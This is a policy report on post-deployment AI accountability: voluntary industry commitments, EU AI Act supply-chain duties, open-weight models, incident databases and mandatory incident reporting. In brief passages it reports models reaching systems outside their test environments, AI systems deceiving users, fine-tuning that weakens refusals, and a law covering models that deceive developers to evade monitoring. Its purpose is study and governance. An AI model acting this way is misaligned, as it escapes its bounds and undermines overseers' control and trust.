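In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as red-teaming, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Wang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company earned a point for each indicator if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

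The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple had joined only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence. Earlier signatories tended to score higher. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The method may explain some of this, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some companies on the list also do little model development, so the promise to secure model weights barely applied to them.

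The study therefore shows that the public could not confirm that companies had kept about half of their promises, but it cannot show that the companies broke them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to monitor them or to tell the public about progress. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's role, and include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report after six months. They also point out that some of the companies might have done the same things without promising to.

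None of the 30 indicators directly measures whether a company monitors its models after release. The closest is about empowering trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. SaferAI's criteria cover continuous monitoring, but only as a written commitment. A company could therefore do well in both studies and still miss most of the harmful conversations on its service.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

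On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the new ones.

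Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
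2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the first three groups and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The concern about hacking came from recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

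The layers address some of the gaps that SaferAI found, especially the lack of internal audit. They also cover deployment, which the 2023 commitments hardly touched. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", but the text includes no penalty for companies that ignore it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start and said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

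Supporters see the lack of detail as useful. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Sacks argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports safety advocates' reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubts that self-policing deserves so much trust after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions.

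Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The deadlines they agreed with the administration in December give this objection some support. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to convene the board committee.

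So a company writes the standards that its auditor will check, and it can hire the auditor a month before settling them. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. Officials and companies had also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American outlet Semafor. These gaps may be normal for a plan that is two months old, and the fixed dates are at least an improvement on the original text, which had none.

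The reporting line is a more lasting weakness. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, so this is second-party evaluation even if the auditor's judgement is independent. The auditor's report then goes to a committee of the developer's own board, which, like Hartford's AI governance board, sits inside the organisation it judges. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomes the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. Developers would still do the daily monitoring, but an executive who wanted to dismiss a warning would no longer control who heard about it.

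## Who answers for a model once other companies build on it?

A developer can monitor only the conversations it has access to. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud services that offer models from several companies, and a software firm can build a product on one of those models without signing a contract with its developer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) traces how information moves along such supply chains. Schnurr wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

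### What each company can see

As in the Hartford example, the developer can retrain the model, the application builder can change the instructions around it, and the deployer can stop using the product. A cloud host adds another company to the chain. It knows which customers use which models and can record their requests or cut off their access, but it doesn't know what anyone did with an answer. Its contract with the developer determines how much of the traffic the developer sees. The application builder can test the finished product but typically can't see the logs on the supplier's side of an API. The deployer can try the product on its own cases but may not know which model it uses.

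Suppliers can be equally unaware of their customers' products. An AI agent that screens job applicants might use a search engine, and the search company would not know that its service had become part of a hiring tool.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hospital example. One AI system rates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses less sensitive alarms for those rated low-risk. The first vendor then releases a routine update that makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives ratings that differ from those in its tests, so it may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. The first vendor's tests would show an improvement, and the second vendor would see no change in its product. Only the hospital runs both systems, and it would have to know about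 the update to think of testing them together.

Participants in a 2024 workshop recommended that firms keep retesting their products as the underlying models change, according to Partnership on AI's summary, *AI Safety in Practice*. This works only if suppliers announce changes without being asked, because customers can't ask about an update they don't know about.

### Is safety a property of the model?

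In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model has no access to the harmful web page behind the link, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

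The setting also affects whether an answer is safe for well-meaning users. "Ibuprofen is a reasonable treatment for a headache" is good advice for most adults but dangerous for someone on blood thinners. A developer can't learn from general tests how often a hospital's chatbot will give that answer to the wrong patient. The hospital has the medical records, so it or a supplier working with it has to test for this.

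In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) proposes that evaluations also examine the deployer. He compares a multinational with lawyers and audit procedures to a small recruitment platform that buys the same tool but can barely supervise it. European law puts both in the same risk class. Terren would assess whether each deployer has the incentives and skills to use the tool responsibly, and whether people can challenge its decisions.

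Narayanan and Kapoor confine their argument mainly to misuse. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse imagery, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely on it for medical or legal advice. They write that treating safety as a property of the model is convenient for companies because it implies that a developer is liable only if its guarantees about the model fail. They think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses, but call the question of responsibility "extremely messy".

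Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, make a similar distinction. Safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, but work on frontier models also addresses dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb or evading human control.

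Leaving these dangers to deployers would be unreliable. Suppose 1,000 companies build on a model that can give bomb-making instructions, and each has a 99% chance of blocking them. About ten will fail, and someone who wants the instructions needs to find only one of them. Some dangers don't involve a deployer at all, as when models in their developers' own test environments reached external systems. Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical about biological weapons partly because they thought the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. They were writing about the models of early 2024, and that argument weakens as models get better at guiding people through practical work.

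Responsibility can sensibly be divided by whether the safety of a model's answer depends on where the model is used. When a hospital uses a model, the developer should answer for whether it gives bomb instructions, because nothing about the hospital would make those acceptable. The hospital and its software supplier should answer for the model's advice on ibuprofen, because whether the drug is safe depends on the patient.

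### How the European Union divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, assigns duties by role. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and education, or as safety-related parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps.

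| Role | Main safety duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; tell builders what it can and cannot do | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | As above, and also evaluate the model, run adversarial tests and reduce risks throughout its life | Same |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, assess the system before sale, monitor it in use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
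| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, suspend it if it seems dangerous | Same |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July because technical standards and national arrangements were running late. So in December 2026 the developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, while builders' and deployers' duties for high-risk systems are at least a year away. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that the high-risk rules will cover systems already in service when they take effect only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch high-risk systems before the rules apply.

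Once the rules apply, information should flow from deployers to the providers of high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their life. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks to the provider and the authorities, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. But neither Article 25, on the supply chain, nor Article 26 requires the provider to tell the developer of the underlying model what it learns. If a hospital's chatbot kept omitting a crisis line number, the software firm that provides the chatbot could find out without the model's developer ever hearing about it.

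A company can also become a provider without changing the technology. Article 25 makes a company the provider if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company sends CVs to a general-purpose chatbot through an API, with a template asking for a ranked shortlist. The company has built a hiring tool and takes on a provider's duties. The outcome is less clear if the company gives the chatbot to all its staff and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs. The rule fits autonomous agents even less well, because an agent might drift into a high-risk task that nobody chose to give it.

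The original provider must then help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, it has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. However, it owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance from the European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for broad use without excluding high-risk uses. These rules encourage providers of general-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses in their terms.

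A separate rule requires providers of high-risk systems to make written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. Schnurr would apply it only to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Those suppliers would then get what they need from their own suppliers. This is practical, since a builder can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify. But if a builder gets a model through another company's cloud, the model's developer would owe the builder nothing directly under this rule, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely doesn't address duties further up the chain. CERRE describes its research as independent, but some members that supported or advised the project, including Microsoft, are suppliers that would benefit from a narrow reading of the rule.

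### When does changing a model make a firm its provider?

Firms often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats such a firm as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes as a sign of such a change that the further training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

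This threshold is very high. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the size, so to reach the threshold a firm would need about a third as much data as the developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion words, that would be 5 trillion. A company that fine-tuned the model on 15 million words would use about a millionth of the original compute.

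Even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may reach its compute threshold today and says it may revise its approach. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and a smaller change with serious effects could in principle still make a firm a provider. Yet the Commission's *General FAQ* tells firms that most fine-tuning will not do so. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a model modified below the threshold complies, and possibly nobody would update its documentation.

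A company that modifies an ordinary model beyond the threshold becomes the provider of the modified model, but it only has to document its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

### Open-weight models

No central log records how people use an open-weight model, and a corrected version doesn't replace the copies they already have. Users can also remove safeguards by leaving out filters, which are separate programs, or by training the model further to undo its tendency to refuse.

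These features also have benefits. The European hospital that ran Qwen3-235B on its own network could keep staff conversations in-house, and no supplier could change the model without the hospital knowing.

The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from documenting them for authorities and builders, unless the models have systemic risk. The Commission reasons that such releases are already transparent. But a builder who has the parameters still has to find out how the model fails, which the developer's test results might have shown. Some open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, such as those whose licences forbid commercial use.

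The law article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* divides duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The developer of a hosted model often ranks high on all four. If the weights are open, the developer may foresee a danger and be best able to test for it, yet have no control over the model after releasing it.

**The original developer** could answer for the decision to publish, including whether it tested the model with its safeguards removed. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent follows similar reasoning. Providers, who had until 2 December 2026 to comply, must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. Their duties over misuse after release depend partly on how they released the system, and the regulation gives open-source releases as an example. Making developers answer for every later use would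 be much harsher. They would be liable for acts they could neither see nor prevent, and some would probably stop publishing models, which would leave the hospital without its private option.

Whoever modifies a model knows what they changed and can compare the model's behaviour before and after. A lower compute threshold would bring more modifiers under the law, but these would include many hobbyists and small firms, some of them trying to make a model safer. Covering only changes that weaken safeguards would be better targeted, but someone would have to test a very large number of models.

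**The host** is a promising candidate when an open-weight model runs in the cloud, because it can keep logs and suspend customers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. CERRE (2025) argues that cloud and model platforms could be central to monitoring risk, although the Act barely covers them. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They also describe a less intrusive precedent, in which Britain's statistics office receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers. Hosts could similarly report which industries use which models without handing over conversations. A website that only offers downloads has no conversations to monitor, and strict rules for cloud hosts would push some users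 towards running models themselves.

The deployer has the most control when it runs the model on its own computers, and it may hold the only record of what went wrong. It is therefore reasonable to make the deployer accountable, but doing so is expensive. Many hospitals and small firms lack the staff to test a model thoroughly, and deployers testing separately would repeat much of the same work. They could share test results or pay a common evaluator, as long as each still tested the parts that depend on its own setting.

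None of this would stop someone who removes a model's safeguards at home to harm others. That person won't report to anyone, and no host will see the requests. Apart from defences at the target, such as email scanners, the last chance to prevent the harm comes when the developer decides whether to publish the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one that its developer can still monitor and withdraw.

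## What can records of AI incidents show?

When a model runs where its developer cannot see it, or a company sees harm and keeps quiet, the public usually learns of the harm only from a victim, a court or a journalist. Several public collections gather these accounts of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm. Some also include near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not.

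### Two collections of news reports

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post about an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system through a web form. Editors review each submission and either open a new incident or add the report to an existing one. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached Incident 1828.

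The editors also have to decide what counts as AI. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes Incident 3 as the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which involved flight-control software rather than a general-purpose model. Anyone counting the failures of general-purpose models first has to separate them from the other entries.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is much larger because it is mostly automated. It takes in clusters of news articles about AI, and a language model labels each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports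 that it had 14,530 earlier in the year, of which 5,312 were hazards.

Many of these entries do not describe an AI system harming anyone. On 4 December the monitor logged two separate hazards for the same fall in Bitcoin's price, which was set off by investors' fears about AI and encryption. The next day it logged a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and an investor's warning about human extinction. The OECD accurately describes the site as an "automated media discourse monitor", but readers could easily mistake the total for a count of harms.

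*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner count by combining the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, then removing OECD entries without actual harm and merging duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, about two-thirds of which came only from the OECD. Other trackers add less evidence than they seem to. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for example, classifies entries from the AIID, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

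### Why most harm never becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass through before it is recorded in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a lasting record, and pass it to somebody who reports it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small changes at each stage compound. If an incident had a 50% chance of passing each of the six stages, about one in 64 incidents would reach the database. If public interest in AI raised each chance to 60%, about one in 21 would, and the number of entries would almost triple even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

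Some kinds of harm are far more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager can be in the news within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press may never be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms rarely produce a single event to report. It also found no child's own account in the records. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

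Incident records collected from social media are still biased, but in a different way. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched X for cases in which AI systems appeared to deceive or work against their users. People who post such cases tend to be technically skilled and free to share their transcripts, whereas professional programmers often aren't free to share theirs. The true rate of these cases is almost certainly higher than the rate of posts about them, but nobody can say by how much without the developers' own monitoring data.

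A few people's interests also shape the AIID. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed election deepfakes there and worked backwards through the local press. This preserved cases that international media had missed, but Atherton warns readers not to conclude that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI harm.

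Companies do little to fill these gaps. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors before and afterwards. In half of the cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before or after 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large. One such harm occurred when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These disclosures are meant for investors, so the omissions may well be lawful, but other people have few other places to find this information.

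### Duplicates and uncertain causes

The OECD's incident monitor groups articles about an event within a moving four-day window, so a lawsuit that produces news in January, March and June can become three incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm in 2025. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

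Even a well-documented entry may leave the cause open. AIID titles often include "allegedly" or "reportedly" because the editors depend on other people's accounts. One 2026 entry concerns a driver who reportedly said that Tesla's driver-assistance mode was on during a fatal crash. The car's logs could probably settle whether it was, but a newspaper article can't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect full evidence about their own systems, while public databases hold only what somebody has published or volunteered. Full logs may not establish the cause either, since they would show what a chatbot wrote to someone in despair but not what that person would have done without it.

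Incident records are much better at showing that something can happen than how often it does. Nineteen of the 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database concern faulty documents and journalism, including invented citations in legal filings. These cases give law firms enough reason to check their citations, however often such errors occur.

### When reports double and use triples

The number of reports depends on three things:

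reports = use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people have one billion conversations with a chatbot in one year and three billion in the next, while reports of harm rise from 100 to 200. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 100 to about 67 per billion conversations. If the share of harms reported stayed the same, the chatbot became safer per use, although twice as many people were harmed.

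Suppose instead that journalists lost interest, and the share of harms reported fell from 10% to 5%. The 100 reports would then represent 1,000 harms and the 200 would represent 4,000, so harm per conversation would have risen by a third. The same reports and the same amount of use are consistent with both cases, so measuring the change in harm per conversation requires knowing the share reported as well as the amount of use.

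The share of incidents that get reported could rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that attention to AI tends to grow with its use, which inflates counts, but that incidents also get less coverage as they become routine. The OECD's adjustment, which measures incidents as a share of all AI news, does not solve this. The OECD says on its website that this share has fallen, but it would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

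Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm in estimates of US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They used OpenAI's figures and web traffic data to estimate that conversations in which users sought support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose about 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell as a share of the total from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor before clean-up.

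The 60% and 33% are probably far too high, because the estimate applies the error rates from OpenAI's hard test cases to ordinary conversations. It also applies them to other companies' chatbots. The fall is more believable than either figure, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out. Even so, in the researchers' model, there was only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per use had risen.

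### Reporting systems in medicine and aviation

In older industries in the United States, companies must report certain harms to a government agency, so this information doesn't depend on newspapers. Doctors, patients or pilots can add their own accounts. Specialists call this adverse-event reporting. An adverse event is a harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

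American drug regulation grew out of disasters. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety tests. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. Amendments in 1962 required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Gailmard and colleagues recount.

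Drug reports also lack a denominator, so analysts often compare shares of reports. If 20 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, and 50 of 10,000 reports about all other drugs do, the shares are 2% and 0.5%. That ratio of four is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure, because its users may already have had liver disease. The same calculation could flag a chatbot with an unusual share of self-harm reports, though one famous lawsuit might produce the same ratio by prompting more reports.

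Aviation also collects near misses. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who nearly made a serious mistake can report it to NASA, which removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the report to punish the pilot. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. Near misses are valuable partly because they are common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

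| System | Who reports | Protection for those who report | Public access | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (FAERS) | Manufacturers must; health workers and patients may | Shield from civil liability for health workers | Yes | FDA |
| Medical devices (MedWatch) | Manufacturers must; health workers and patients may | Same | Yes | FDA |
| Aviation (ASRS) | Nobody must; aviation staff may | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Anonymised reports | NASA, for the FAA |
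| AIID | Nobody must; anyone may | None | Yes | A non-profit |

### Design choices for AI

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, including these four, and recommend starting with a narrow list of severe events that trigger a report, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by the AI itself and security breaches. Broad criteria can leave an agency with too many trivial reports. Regulators would review the list regularly, as California has done with its data breach law, which it amended to cover biometric data. However, a narrow list would leave out many of the slow harms that the news also misses.

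Companies can avoid reporting when the rules are vague about what triggers it. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that did so by denying that a defect existed or that it concerned safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same defect. Some US states left a loophole by exempting encrypted data from their breach-notification laws. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

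Gailmard and colleagues favour a legal duty to report for the main developers and voluntary reporting for everyone else. But a deployer is often the first to learn that someone has been harmed, as in the Hartford example, and this plan would not require it to report. The FDA's rules for medical devices are stricter on this point, requiring reports from certain health-care facilities as well as manufacturers. A similar duty for hospitals and other large deployers of AI, limited to deaths and serious injuries, would cover many of the incidents that this plan could miss.

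Whether reports should be confidential depends on their purpose. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Confidentiality therefore helps people learn about failures, but it also protects whoever was at fault. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is deliberately unable to judge the pilot, as a forum in Bovens's sense could. Gailmard and colleagues would let the public see anonymised data, and all 11 systems they studied allow at least some access.

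Somebody must then analyse the reports. Gailmard and colleagues propose sending each one to the agency that knows the field. For example, a report of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. They also want universities involved. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, academic researchers investigated drug reactions and identified some faster than the FDA did alone. In cybersecurity, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated repairs to thousands of software flaws since the first large internet attack, in 1988.

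### What carries over to AI

Wei and Heim studied nine industries and think several practices could transfer to AI, including clear thresholds, legal protection for volunteers and collecting reports of near misses. They are less sure about copying ASRS as a whole. When the US railways set up a version of it, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Aviation had regulators who worked closely with the industry, and unions that helped run some related programmes. AI developers compete fiercely, guard their technical information and have almost no unions.

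A pilot knows what a near collision looks like and has a professional reason to report it, while someone who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot and happens to ignore it may never know that anything went wrong. A developer can also change a hosted model overnight, unlike a batch of medicine, which stays the same after it leaves the factory. A useful AI report would therefore need to record the exact version and settings.

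Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model for AI than aviation reporting. Pesticides harm farm workers, consumers and wildlife, and the evidence is held by poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments. The United States therefore uses an untidy set of reporting channels. General-purpose AI reaches even more kinds of people, and Wei and Heim think it may likewise need several channels. But they warn about fragmentation. US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap, and this makes the data hard to combine.

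### Linking incidents to use

Even with better reporting, incident records would not show how much AI systems are used, which is needed to calculate how often incidents occur. Gailmard and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of their proposal. Vaccine researchers partly solve the same problem with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on medical records. Because these records show who received a vaccine as well as who fell ill, researchers can calculate rates and compare groups.

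Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose something similar for AI. They want governments to help connect information about which products and industries use a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. In one of their examples, many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, so a bias in one system could shut the same applicants out of jobs across an industry.

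An incident database might not show whether a new version of a screening model caused employers to reject more applicants with foreign-sounding names. Each applicant sees only a few rejections, all with plausible explanations, while employers see only their own decisions and the developer may not know who was hired. The database might contain two or three complaints, with nothing to connect them.

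If the data were linked, researchers could start with records of which employers switched to the new version and when. Suppose the rejection rate for these applicants rose from 60% to 66% at employers that switched, and from 60% to 61% at similar employers that did not. The difference between the two increases, five percentage points, would be a reasonable first estimate of the model's effect. Researchers would then check that the jobs, the other applicants and their rejection rates had not changed in some other way. Usage logs could provide a further test, because if the model was responsible, the effect should be largest where recruiters followed its rankings most closely.

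Collecting such data would be difficult. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that people put private information into prompts and that sales figures broken down by industry are commercially sensitive. Volunteers who donate their chat logs may not be typical users, and a company that must publish statistics on misuse has a reason to detect less of it. Governments could ask companies to share the data, but those with the most to hide might decline. A law could compel them to share it. Britain's Digital Economy Act already lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys.

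Some denominators, such as the total use and industry figures that Stein and colleagues want hosts to report, don't require private messages. Deployers could supply more detail, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls their internal audit data the most direct way to get such figures. A quarterly count of conversations by model version and industry would let outsiders see whether incident reports were growing faster than use, which they mostly have to guess now, though it wouldn't explain any single injury.

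## Who must report an AI incident, and who investigates it?

Public incident databases depend on journalists and volunteers, but a few laws now require developers to report certain failures to a government. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken into someone else's systems. The US duties come from three state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act also requires reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) and for high-risk systems (Article 73).

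### Five legal duties

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the law makes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | Anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor, from 2027 |
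| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | Anonymised yearly summary for the governor and other authorities, from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | As in New York | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general; urgent cases as in California | Anonymised yearly public summary, from 2029 |
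| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident happened | Nothing |

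The state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
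2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

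Only the fourth can apply when an incident has injured nobody and done limited damage. The definition also fits poorly with the harms that wide use tends to cause. If a patient died after following a chatbot's bad advice, the developer would probably not have to report the death to any of the three states, because it had not lost control of the model in the usual sense.

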